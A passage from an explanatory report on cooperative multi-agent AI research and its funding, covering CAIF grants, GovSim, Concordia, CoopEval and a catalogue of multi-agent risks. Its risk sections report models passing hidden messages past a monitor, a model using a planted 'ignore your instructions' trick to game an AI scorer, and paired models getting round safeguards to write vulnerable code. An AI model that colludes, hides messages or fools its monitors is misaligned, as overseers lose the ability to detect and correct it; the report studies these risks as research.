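The sum of the rewards is 1 + *p*, which is highest when the robot only cooks. Multiplying the third flatmate's reward by three changes the sum to 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − *p*, which is highest when the robot only cleans, even though nobody's preferences have changed. A system that infers rewards from behaviour cannot determine which scale is right, because the flatmate would make the same choices under both.

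Voting avoids this problem by using only rankings. Under the Borda count, each person gives a policy one point for every alternative they rank below it. A realistic system has far too many policies to list, since even ten situations with four possible actions each allow more than a million. Alamdari and colleagues therefore measure volume instead of counting, representing each policy as a point in a space based on how often it would take each action in each situation. A person's score for a policy is the fraction of that space occupied by policies they rank below it.

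For the robot, the space is a line from 0 to 1. Cooking 70% of the time scores 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.7, and cooking all the time scores 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The Borda count therefore chooses constant cooking on any reward scale, which leaves the third flatmate with nothing.

Nash welfare multiplies the rewards. The product *p* × *p* × (1 − *p*) is highest at *p* = 2/3, so the third flatmate gets a third of the robot's time. Tripling one person's rewards triples every product and leaves the choice unchanged, but adding a constant to them can change it. If the third flatmate's reward is 2 − *p* instead of 1 − *p*, the product is highest when the robot only cooks. Alamdari and colleagues want rules that make the same choice after either kind of change.

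The proportional veto core is one rule that does. It lets any share of the people veto the same share of the policies. The third flatmate can veto every point above *p* = 2/3, which is a third of the line, and the other two together can veto every point below it. Only 2/3 is left. Maximizing Nash welfare gives the same result here, but the proportional veto core uses only people's rankings of the policies.

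These rules describe what a system with several principals should aim for. They assume the system knows everyone's preferences accurately. A developer would still have to show that a trained agent follows the chosen policy.

### How separate learners come to cooperate

Agents that learn separately cannot choose a common policy, and whether they cooperate depends on how they adapt to each other. Wolfram Barfuss at the University of Bonn received €172,000 to study when such agents cooperate without a designer intending it. CAIF lists *Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) as an output of the grant.

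Simulations of many learning agents are slow, noisy and hard to interpret. Barfuss and colleagues propose studying equations for the average course of learning instead. For each agent,

X′(s, a) = X(s, a) · exp(η · δ(s, a)) / Z.

Here X(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*, and X′ is the probability after the next learning step. The learning rate is η. The term δ measures how much better the action turned out than the agent expected, counting future rewards, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

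If δ is 1 point higher for cooperating than for defecting and η is 0.1, each step multiplies the odds of cooperation by about 1.105. An agent that cooperates half the time moves to 52.5%, but one that cooperates 10% of the time moves only to 10.9%. Cooperation therefore spreads slowly while it is rare. Meanwhile, δ keeps changing because the other agents are learning too.

In Barfuss and colleagues' example, two agents gain from defecting, but each defector adds 10 percentage points to the chance that their environment collapses. After a collapse, each agent loses 5 points a round, and the environment has only a 1% chance of recovering each round. By a rough calculation, an agent that values each round at 90% of the one before would lose about 46 points from a collapse, so a 10% risk means an expected loss of about 4.6. For an agent that values each round at half the one before, the same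 risk means an expected loss of about 1 point. If defecting brought 2 points immediately, only the less patient agent would do better to defect.

The paper sets out a research programme more than it reports results. Its equations work best for a few agents in small environments, and they average out random variation in learning. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) found that this variation can itself help agents cooperate, so the averaged equations may miss an important effect.

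### The Concordia contest

For the NeurIPS 2024 contest, CAIF and its partners switched to language-model agents. The proposal, *The Concordia Contest*, called for agents that could cooperate through natural language despite competing interests, differing values and misunderstandings. The contest ran on Concordia, software for text-based worlds that resemble tabletop role-playing games. A game-master program reads what each agent tries to do and determines what happens.

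In the five kinds of scenario, agents haggled over fruit, agreed with friends on a pub, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between two villages, or played a series of small games on a reality show. Contestants wrote only the code around the model, such as the parts that handled memory and prepared prompts. Every agent used Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, so that teams could not win by paying for a better one. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* page, the contest had 197 participants, 878 submission attempts and 25 teams in the final evaluation.

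Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the contest's results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* and thank CAIF for sponsoring it. As in Melting Pot, agents met unfamiliar partners, sometimes as the majority and sometimes as the minority. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required them.

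CAIF announced in March 2025 that 15 submissions beat its best baseline. The later statistical analysis found that only five agents did significantly better than a simple "rational agent", and that most did about as well or worse.

Smith and colleagues conclude that few agents could carry their skills from one kind of scenario to another. Agents lost track of their goals or acted selfishly, and the model sometimes produced irrelevant text. Several contestants also reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios than on the 14 hidden ones, a sign that they had fitted their agents to the practice set. Since every team used the same small model, the contest mainly compares ways of building an agent around it and gives little idea of what a stronger model would do.

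### GovSim and the shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) compared 15 models in a simulation called GovSim. In its fishing scenario, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The agents then see each other's catches and can talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses for good.

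When the lake is full, the five can take 10 tons each, 50 in total, and the lake will hold 100 tons again the next month. If each takes 12 tons, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. If they repeat this, 20 tons remain and grow to 40. In the third month they try to take 60 tons again and empty the lake. Two other scenarios, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

A group survives if the resource lasts 12 months. Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each scenario, 15 runs in all. These were the only models in their main comparison that ever survived:

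| Model | Runs survived | Survival rate | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 53.3% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 46.7% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 of 15 | 40.0% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 20.0% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 6.7% | 3.9 |

The rates are imprecise because there were so few runs. Even if the runs were independent, GPT-4o's true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 75%.

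When Piatti and colleagues stopped the four best models from conversing, overuse of the resource rose by 22%. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable level. In a separate test of the models on their own, none chose a sustainable catch more than about 30% of the time. A greedy newcomer could also weaken the agreements. When one joined a group of four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate was 33%, compared with 53% in the ordinary game.

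Piatti and colleagues added one sentence telling each agent that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. The effect was large, with groups surviving four months longer on average. They call this "universalization", the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which many models had trouble working out, so some of the improvement may come from not having to calculate it.

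CAIF paid for part of GovSim. Its grant list includes the simulation under a $293,574 award to Max Kleiman-Weiner at the University of Washington, and the paper acknowledges CAIF alongside German, Swiss and American funders. But the grant began in 2024 and the paper first appeared that April, so other money probably covered much of the early work. Researchers still use the simulation, for example to study self-government in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026).

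### The other grants

Five more grants from these years went to universities in the United States:

- Joseph Halpern at Cornell received $123,682 to define intention, including the shared intentions of a group, and to design ways for agents to signal what they intend.
- Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes at Harvard received $140,000 for methods in which one agent, or the designer of the game, commits to a strategy first in order to encourage others to cooperate.
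- Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford received $500,000 to model how people judge whether an agent helped or hindered another.
- Natasha Jaques at the University of Washington and Sergey Levine at Berkeley received $450,000 to measure negotiation, deception and related skills in language models that talk with people.
- Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman at the University of Michigan received $347,424 to standardise measures of cooperation for both trained agents and language models.

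Most of these projects were still running at the end of 2024. In *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, Tilli (2025) warned that it was too early to judge many of CAIF's grants.

### How newer models behave

The models in the Concordia contest and the first GovSim study are now old. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and compared them with the older GPT-4o. The paper's acknowledgements include CAIF and the AI Safety Fund, so it is also funded work.

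The models played four games in which everyone gains if all cooperate, but each player has an incentive to defect. In a single round, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned at length first. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

This result is less worrying than it sounds, because Tewolde and colleagues instructed every model to maximise its own points, and defecting does that in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. The result shows that newer models follow such an instruction competently, but not how they would act for a principal who also cared about the other player.

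Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in ways that can make cooperation pay even for selfish players:

- Repetition: the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- Reputation: players change partners and see their new partners' past moves.
- Mediation: players can let a neutral program act for them, and it can cooperate on condition that everyone delegates.
- Contracts: players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

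The clearest example is a contract in a prisoner's dilemma. Both players get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. A lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose both sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other player 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

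The table gives average payoffs, where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column is a calculation of what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned most.

| Rule | Equal mix of models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| One round, no added rule | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partners' moves only | 32% | not calculated |
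| Reputation, with longer chains of history | 23% | not calculated |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In theory all these rules can sustain full cooperation, so the differences come from the models. Reputation worked badly because the models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. This matters for multi-principal deployments, where an agent may meet a new partner in every transaction.

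The figures for contracts and mediation depend on enforcement. In the experiment, the software always made the agreed payments and the mediator always acted as promised. Two companies would need an institution to do the same for their agents. Even then, as Tewolde and colleagues point out, universal defection remains a possible equilibrium under each of these rules.

### Do results from games carry over to deployed agents?

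There are good reasons to doubt that results from these games apply to agents doing real work. The players in CoopEval know every payoff and choose among two to four actions, whereas a purchasing agent has to guess what the supplier wants and can send messages, edit files and call other programs. Piatti and colleagues describe GovSim's resource scenarios as simplified.

The experiments add to the doubt because modest changes within a game greatly altered the results. GovSim groups lasted four months longer when given one extra sentence. Changing partners after every round cut cooperation in CoopEval roughly in half compared with repeated play. Some Concordia agents did well in practice scenarios and much worse in hidden ones that tested the same skills. An ability that doesn't carry over to a new scenario is unlikely to carry over to a company's purchasing system. Tešić and colleagues also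 leave open whether their ability profiles would hold in another set of games.

The objection is weaker for language models than for the trained agents of Melting Pot. A network trained to play Clean Up can do nothing else, but a company could use the model that played CoopEval to negotiate with suppliers. Games also allow comparisons that are rarely possible in a live system. Piatti and colleagues learned that conversation mattered by removing it and leaving everything else unchanged.

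How far a result carries over depends on the conclusion being drawn. GPT-4o's 53% survival rate cannot be used as an estimate for a company's agents, which have a different model, different instructions and different incentives. But the games give a strong reason to doubt a developer's claim that its agents cooperate reliably because the underlying model is cooperative by nature. The same models cooperated under some rules and defected under others, so the developer would have to test the agents under the rules they will face.

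Some funders have taken the objection seriously enough to exclude toy systems from a joint call in 2026. A more direct way to answer it would be to run the same agents in a game and in a realistic deployment and check whether results in the game predict which agents fail in deployment. Neither contest did this, nor did GovSim or CoopEval.

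## 2025: a catalogue of multi-agent risks and a revised grant programme

In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) published a catalogue of ways groups of AI agents can fail. Two months earlier it had announced changes to its grant programme, after a year in which it awarded less than half of its grant budget. By the end of 2025 it was also questioning the simulated dilemmas that many of its grantees had studied.

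### Three kinds of failure

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) covers risks that appear, or become much harder to manage, when several AI agents interact. CAIF researchers organised the work, and its 44 authors include Conitzer, Foerster, Barfuss and several other recipients of CAIF grants. The acknowledgements list CAIF's support for Schroeder de Witt, so the catalogue counts as funded output, though it comes from the foundation itself rather than a single grant.

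Hammond and colleagues sort failures by how far the agents' goals agree and by whether people want the agents to cooperate:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together.
- Conflict: agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for one of them without being worse for any other. This covers war, but also an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later.
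- Collusion: agents cooperate, usually in secret and at someone else's expense, where people want them to compete.

There is already a documented case of collusion outside the laboratory. German petrol stations began widely adopting pricing algorithms in 2017. Assad and colleagues, cited in the catalogue, found that adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with some competition. The algorithms apparently learned that high prices were profitable.

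Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, which greater ability may make worse because the agents' goals are still opposed to what people want. When Motwani and colleagues asked language models to pass hidden messages past an equally capable monitor, GPT-2 could not do it, GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time and GPT-4 26%. A safety case that relies on agents being unable to collude could therefore fail when the developer upgrades the model.

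### Seven risk factors

The catalogue also describes seven overlapping mechanisms, or "risk factors", that can lead to these failures. Hammond and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete.

- Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others don't. Shearer and colleagues trained a trading agent to maximise profit, and it learned to mislead other traders by manipulating a financial benchmark.
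- Network effects: a small change to one agent or connection can alter the behaviour of a whole network. A news story, for instance, can lose accuracy as one model after another rewrites it.
- Selection pressures: training methods and users' choices favour some traits over others. Vallinder and Hughes let agents in a repeated social dilemma inherit successful strategies from earlier generations. Groups of Claude agents kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time, GPT-4 groups started at about 70% and declined, and Gemini groups often fell below 60%.
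- Destabilising dynamics: agents that react to each other can start a feedback loop. In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon adjusted to each other's prices until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make binding promises miss good deals, but agents that can make them can also make binding threats. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. The threat was credible because people would have had little chance to stop the launch.
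- Emergent agency: a group may have abilities or goals that none of its members has. Separate programs that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals could together design a dangerous compound.
- Multi-agent security: groups of agents offer new means of attack and new targets. Jones and colleagues divided the job of writing vulnerable code between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model without them. The pair succeeded 43% of the time, while each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time.

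The evidence behind these factors is uneven. Jones and colleagues measured something an attacker could do with real language models, while the textbook and Perimeter examples involve no advanced AI. Emergent agency is the only factor without a case study, and Hammond and colleagues know of no example of advanced AI agents forming a dangerous collective agent. Chaotic learning becomes more common in theoretical models as the number of agents grows, but Hammond and colleagues had not seen it in frontier systems either. They also cite later studies of the 2010 flash crash, which Critch and Krueger had used as a warning. Those studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

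Other researchers have since taken up the list or built similar ones. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites the seven factors when it defines multi-agent risk as a category for safety tests. Reid and colleagues use two categories for agents under a single organisation: miscoordination, and the spread of errors, wrong beliefs, private data or malicious instructions from agent to agent. They add others only when several organisations are involved.

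### Experiments on driving and rewritten news

Hammond and colleagues ran three small experiments on risks for which they found no suitable example in history or earlier research. Some of the case studies came from a 2023 hackathon, and the models used were already old when the catalogue appeared.

The driving experiment tested whether agents with the same goal can fail because they follow different conventions. The researchers trained one version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. The American version learned to move right for an emergency vehicle and the Indian version to move left. In each simulation, an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. Another model, GPT-4 Vision, described the scene, and each version then chose an action such as "move to right lane" or "maintain speed". A run counted as a failure if the two actions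 conflicted and blocked the ambulance.

Two ordinary copies of GPT-3.5 failed in 2 of 40 runs (5%), while the two specialised versions failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%). This difference is much too large to be due to chance, but it was likely from the start because the researchers had taught the specialised models opposite rules. The 77.5% figure is also not an estimate for real traffic, where, as Hammond and colleagues point out, cars have complex sensors and continuous control.

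The experiment is more useful as a warning about testing. Each specialised version would have behaved correctly on a road where everyone followed its rule. A developer who tested one version alone, or with copies of itself, would probably have found nothing wrong.

The second experiment measured how much of a news story survives repeated rewriting. The researchers collected 100 articles from BuzzFeed, and GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions and answers for each. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone. After each rewrite, a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 answered the questions from the new text, and GPT-4 marked the answers. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

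If the decline was steady, each rewrite lost about 6% of the answers that were still correct. A test of a single rewrite would then have shown about 90% accuracy, which some publishers might accept. A safety case for a chain of agents therefore needs to include the maximum length of the chain as well as the error rate of one agent.

Hammond and colleagues present this as evidence that chains of models can spread falsehoods. The score doesn't distinguish omitted facts from incorrect ones, so some of the decline may be lost detail. A similar study by Acerbi and Stubbersfield gives separate evidence of distortion. It found that such chains can reinforce gender stereotypes.

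### Why aligning each agent is not enough

Like Dafoe and colleagues in 2020, Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning each agent with its principal does not make a group of agents safe. They add that even capable, aligned agents with almost identical goals can cause a disaster.

Suppose, for example, that the agents of two power companies must agree on a plan during a shortage. Plan A is worth 101 points to the first company and 100 to the second, and plan B is worth 100 to the first and 101 to the second. If the agents act on different plans, the grid fails and each company loses 10,000 points. The companies' interests are almost the same, since each gains only one point from getting its preferred plan, and each agent serves its own company faithfully. But the grid still fails if each agent insists on its company's preferred plan and expects the other to give way.

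If the agents had identical goals, one could announce a plan and the other could follow it, since neither would gain by lying or deviating. The one-point difference gives each agent a reason to be the one that announces the plan. Hammond and colleagues therefore want safety researchers to work on cooperation as well as alignment. They accept that this helps less when the principals are bitterly opposed, and add that not deploying agents at all may then be the best way to avoid worsening the conflict.

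Failures can also be correlated, meaning they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Suppose a developer uses three monitors that each miss 1% of attacks. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only one attack in a million. If they run on the same model and share its blind spots, all three could miss one attack in a hundred.

One reason to expect such correlations is that only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so many products run on the same ones. Another is that different models learn from overlapping data, and some from text that other models wrote. Hammond and colleagues suggest using a variety of models, introducing updates gradually and watching for agents that behave alike. They do not measure how strong the correlation is or how much these steps would reduce it. Still, the argument is enough to undercut any safety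 case that multiplies the miss rates of several monitors without evidence that the monitors fail independently.

In the driving experiment, the ordinary copies of GPT-3.5 probably did well because they were the same model and tended to make the same choice. A developer who replaces some of them with a different model may reduce the risk of shared blind spots but lose some of that coordination.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has since advised developers to consider how failures could be correlated across shared components. It also recommends testing across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure, even if each agent has passed its own evaluation.

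Collusion between AI systems is a separate threat to safety methods that use one system to check another. The researcher Eric Drexler has argued that developers can prevent it fairly easily by restricting what the systems say to each other, what they learn from and what goals they have. Hammond and colleagues answer that very few studies have tested whether these safety methods withstand collusion.

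The checking system can also be attacked. In the third experiment, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, on 120 invented documents. The documents mentioned that a language model may obey a text telling it to ignore its instructions and output the number 1000. The researchers then asked the trained model to write film reviews that would score as high as possible on a scale from 0 to 10. When it expected another language model to score the reviews, it used the trick in about 4% of cases and received a score of 1000. When it expected a human, it never tried. Further training that rewarded high scores quickly made the attempts more frequent.

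The 4% rate is weak evidence about other models because the researchers planted the trick in the training documents. But nobody told the model to use the trick, so a developer who measures a monitor's accuracy on ordinary outputs may overestimate how well the monitor will do against an agent that has learned to fool it.

### A programme short of good proposals

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) ran four application rounds in 2024 and funded three proposals worth about £660,000 in total, less than half of what it had budgeted, according to its December 2024 *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*. A large majority of the applications fell outside the programme's scope, and CAIF accepted none without conditions or revisions. At that point, a lack of suitable proposals limited the programme more than a lack of money did.

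For 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) asked applicants to choose from a list of research areas. Caltech's *Cooperative AI Research Grants 2025*, a notice to the university's researchers, lists eight, including collusion, multi-agent security and the use of AI to help people cooperate. The two high-priority areas were evaluating the capabilities (what an agent can do) and the propensities (what it tends to do) that matter for cooperation. CAIF's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* adds that the same propensity can help or harm depending on the context. For example, a tendency to punish may discourage cheating or prolong a feud.

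CAIF also changed how it chooses projects:

- It reduced the number of rounds from four a year to two and asked for a short pre-proposal first. Only the best applicants then write a full proposal, which they can revise after comments from reviewers.
- It opened an early-career track with up to £100,000 for projects of up to 12 months.
- It moved final recommendations from outside advisors to its own staff.
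- It decided to reject weak proposals sooner and to give feedback to fewer applicants. CAIF expected this to cut the work in the early stages by about 40%, at the price of a few mistaken rejections.

Moving decisions to staff involves a trade-off. CAIF originally relied on outside researchers partly to avoid the bias that can arise when a few people hold all the power. But those researchers were often busy and changed from round to round, so nobody learned much from earlier decisions or was accountable for them. Under the new system, advisors can still review the shortlist and make independent recommendations.

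The shortage of proposals seems to have eased quickly. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's (CAIF) *Research Grants 2025*, the first round of 2025 drew so many strong applications that CAIF postponed the next deadline to late 2025 or early 2026. In June 2026, CAIF joined several larger funders in a funding call worth up to $10 million.

### Five more grants and the total so far

In July 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation added five grants to its public list:

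| Recipient | Institution | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eugene Vinitsky | New York University | $150,974 | 2024–2025 |
| Mia Taylor | Center on Long-Term Risk | £74,344 | 2025–2026 |
| Sophia Hatz | Uppsala University | SEK 639,830 | 2025–2026 |
| Finale Doshi-Velez | Harvard University | $213,707 | 2024–2027 |
| Research team | Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) | SEK 373,000 | 2025 |

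The grants to Vinitsky and Doshi-Velez started in 2024, before the new selection process began, so at most three of the five could have resulted from the reform. All five entries describe planned work rather than findings.

Vinitsky's project continues the work on cooperation with strangers that the Melting Pot contest began. An agent will practise with varied partners and learn to adapt to a new one after a few encounters. To speed this up, the method favours strategies with short descriptions, which should be easier to learn and coordinate on. The test is Welfare Diplomacy, a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players gain from their people's welfare as well as from conquest. The test will measure whether the agent can form stable coalitions with unknown partners and resist exploitation.

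Taylor is studying how models acquire goals that concern other agents, such as spite. The question is whether a model is more likely to develop such a goal during reinforcement learning if its earlier training data contained more behaviour consistent with that goal. If so, developers could lower the risk by changing the data. Such evidence would suit the broader view of safety cases that Feakins and colleagues favour, which includes how a developer trained its agents.

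Hatz, a researcher in peace and conflict studies, received the first early-career grant to develop measures of AI systems' ability to coerce others. Such measures could help CAIF apply its policy of differential progress, which favours cooperative skills over harmful ones.

The last two projects have less to do with the safety of deployed agents. Doshi-Velez's team will use AI to support negotiators in humanitarian crises. The team will use language models to extract information from case files and multi-agent reinforcement learning to suggest strategies for forming coalitions. It plans to test the method first with lay users in invented scenarios and then with working negotiators. SIPRI's grant paid for a preliminary study, aimed mainly at diplomats, of how interactions between AI agents could threaten international peace.

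The published record up to July 2025 shows 17 Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) grants, including the 12 earlier ones on its list. Together they are worth about $3.09 million, £251,000, €172,000 and SEK 1.01 million. At rough exchange rates that is $3.7 million, or about a quarter of CAIF's original $15 million commitment. Fifteen of the grants went to universities. The total leaves out CAIF's spending on events and fellowships, and four 2025 grants that it had made but not yet described.

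### How CAIF judges its impact

CAIF's first years are difficult to evaluate because, as Tilli wrote in March 2025, such work typically takes years to have a measurable effect. CAIF's impact report, which covers the period up to the end of 2024, therefore concentrates on what CAIF did and why it expects this to help. Tilli sees many early signs of promise. In the 2024 summer school, 74% of participants said that it had made them more motivated to pursue a career in cooperative AI. Most participants in a retreat for senior researchers said that it had led to new collaborations.

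These figures show interest in the field but not whether any AI system became safer. Participation numbers can also be a poor guide to results. Tilli calls the 2024 Concordia contest successful and cites the number of submissions, although few of the agents clearly beat a simple baseline. A more informative measure would be how often developers use funded results when they test or design their agents.

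CAIF also supports early-career researchers. In January 2025 it announced its first 16 PhD fellows, chosen from 150 applicants, and a second group followed in February 2026. One of the first fellows, at the University of Cape Town, studies how agents can learn to cooperate from recorded data instead of live experiments, which might be impractical. CAIF supported two more researchers in MATS, a separate training programme. Tilli and Eddington (2025), in *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*, report that one developed a way to measure how much power a language-model agent has in its environment. The other studied how well models judge what they and other models know.

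### From simulated dilemmas to the properties of agents

In the Cooperative AI Foundation essay *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (November 2025), Tilli argued that more experiments with the prisoner's dilemma were unlikely to show how advanced agents will behave in the real world. Tilli considers cooperation in such experiments weak evidence of safety because the games are simple, the results are sensitive to wording, and models have probably read about the famous games in their training data. More complex games make it hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Models may also recognise that they are in a test and behave differently.

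Tilli's most interesting objection is that an agent may cooperate only because it is bad at pursuing its own goal. Such cooperation could disappear as models improve. The later CoopEval results fit this concern, since the newer models defected far more often than GPT-4o in single rounds.

Tilli proposes to study the properties of agents instead of whole scenarios. Researchers would find out how a property affects what happens when agents interact, and separately measure how far a given agent has it. The proposed properties, which came out of a workshop at CAIF's 2025 retreat, fall into five clusters. These are examples of the questions in each:

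- Motivation: does the agent dislike it when others benefit?
- Understanding of itself and others: can it tell whom to trust?
- Communication and commitment: does it keep a promise when that is costly?
- Norms: does it notice existing rules and follow them?
- Strategy: how easily can other agents exploit it?

A researcher can test one property with many different tasks, which makes it easier to rule out the effects of wording or reasoning ability. Some of these tasks may also be harder for a model to recognise as tests. Tilli does not classify the properties as good or bad, because their effects depend on the agent's other properties and on where it operates.

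The proposal would split a safety case's claim about a group of agents into two premises. The first is that each agent has a certain property, and the second is that groups of agents with this property avoid a certain failure. A developer could test its own agents for the property. The second premise is much harder to support, and it became a subject of proofs and experiments in 2026. Tilli's example of evidence for it is the "universalization" result from GovSim, which is ambiguous because the added sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit. In a multi-principal deployment, the developer would also need to know whether other companies' agents have the property.

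*Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* (Tilli, 2026) distinguishes individual properties, which researchers can observe in an agent on its own, from interactive ones, which appear only in relation to other agents. How much an agent values future rewards is probably an individual property, while whether it treats its partners equally is an interactive one. Testing interactive properties brings back part of the problem that the approach was supposed to avoid, because researchers have to test agents in combination. Twenty kinds of agent form 190 different pairs, and larger groups allow many more combinations.

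Tilli also admits in the 2025 essay that the results may depend heavily on how researchers define each property. If they overlook an important one or define it badly, earlier findings could lose their value. Tilli therefore still sees simulated dilemmas as a useful check on predictions. Researchers could, for instance, measure the properties of several agents, predict which groups will preserve GovSim's lake, and then run the simulation to test the prediction.

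## 2024 to 2026: multi-agent work in larger funding calls

The grants that the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) had listed by July 2025 totalled about $3.7 million. By then several bigger funders were also paying for research on groups of agents, mostly as a small part of general AI safety programmes. In 2026 interactions between agents became the main subject of two large programmes, a British one worth nearly £50 million and an international call worth up to $10 million.

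### A few grants in broader programmes

The Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, had a separate track for multi-agent security. In its *Request for Proposals*, the institute sought ways to stop AI systems from colluding against people, agents that can find and enforce deals that benefit everyone involved, and tools that help groups of people decide together. It preferred prototypes to pure theory. Grants typically ranged from $10,000 to over $300,000. The institute gives $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, apparently across all its tracks.

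One funded project developed methods for detecting collusion in large populations of reinforcement-learning agents from limited observations of their actions. This could be useful when agents have different principals, because an outside observer can often see what the agents do but not their private messages or weights. Another project, described on an earlier version of the Foresight Institute's page, set out to test whether agents can hide messages from an overseer and how they exploit each other in negotiations. Other grants had less to do with deployed agents, such as one for a web application used in workshops where officials and company staff play through possible futures of AI. The institute's descriptions give the projects' aims but list no papers. In 2025 the institute announced a change of focus and said it would fund only a few exceptional multi-agent projects in its third-quarter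 round.

The AI Safety Fund began in late 2023 with over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic partners. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total. The fund had asked for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content. It did not specifically request multi-agent research, but two of the 11 projects are about groups of agents. The Institute for Decentralized AI is studying how to oversee networks of agents without a central overseer, and the University of Toronto is studying how sanctions, such as punishing agents that break a rule, regulate groups of language-model agents. If both received the average amount, they got about $900,000 together.

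CoopEval acknowledges both the fund and CAIF, so at least one multi-agent result counts as the fund's output. SanctSim, a simulation that Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto presented at a Cooperative AI Foundation seminar in September 2025, may be another. Its subject and university match the Toronto grant, but that is not enough to attribute the simulation to the grant.

The UK AI Security Institute's Systemic Safety Grants were about what happens when AI enters hospitals, financial markets and other systems that society depends on. One objective, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, was to investigate how AI systems interact with their social, economic and technical surroundings. The institute chose 20 projects from over 300 applications and gave each up to £200,000. Three of the titles in the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* concern groups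 of agents:

- Researchers at the University of Edinburgh are studying agents in competitive and cooperative games.
- Yali Du at King's College London is evaluating how groups of generative agents cooperate.
- A team at the University of Leeds is studying strategic decisions and cooperation among agents in telecommunications.

Together these three received at most £600,000. The Leeds project has the most obvious use in a safety case because it deals with a particular industry. A telecom operator could compare the simulated agents with its own, whereas somebody would first have to show that a result about agents in a general game applies to telecom networks. The institute expected findings within 12 months, and its announcement describes only the plans.

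### The Alignment Project and independent models

The UK AI Security Institute also leads a much larger fund, the Alignment Project. It launched in July 2025 with over £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, when it announced its first 60 grants, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives the same totals and says OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. Both announcements describe the £27 million as money available for research, but a later page, the institute's *The Alignment Project*, says the first round awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects, which works out at roughly £450,000 each.

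There may not be a second cohort soon. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute still told applicants on its *Our priority research areas* page to expect a new round that summer. By August it thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it planned other academic grants.

The Alignment Project aims to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and to design systems that do not try. Multi-agent questions come up mainly in its research area on economics and game theory. Even there, much of the agenda treats alignment as a game between one human principal and one AI agent.

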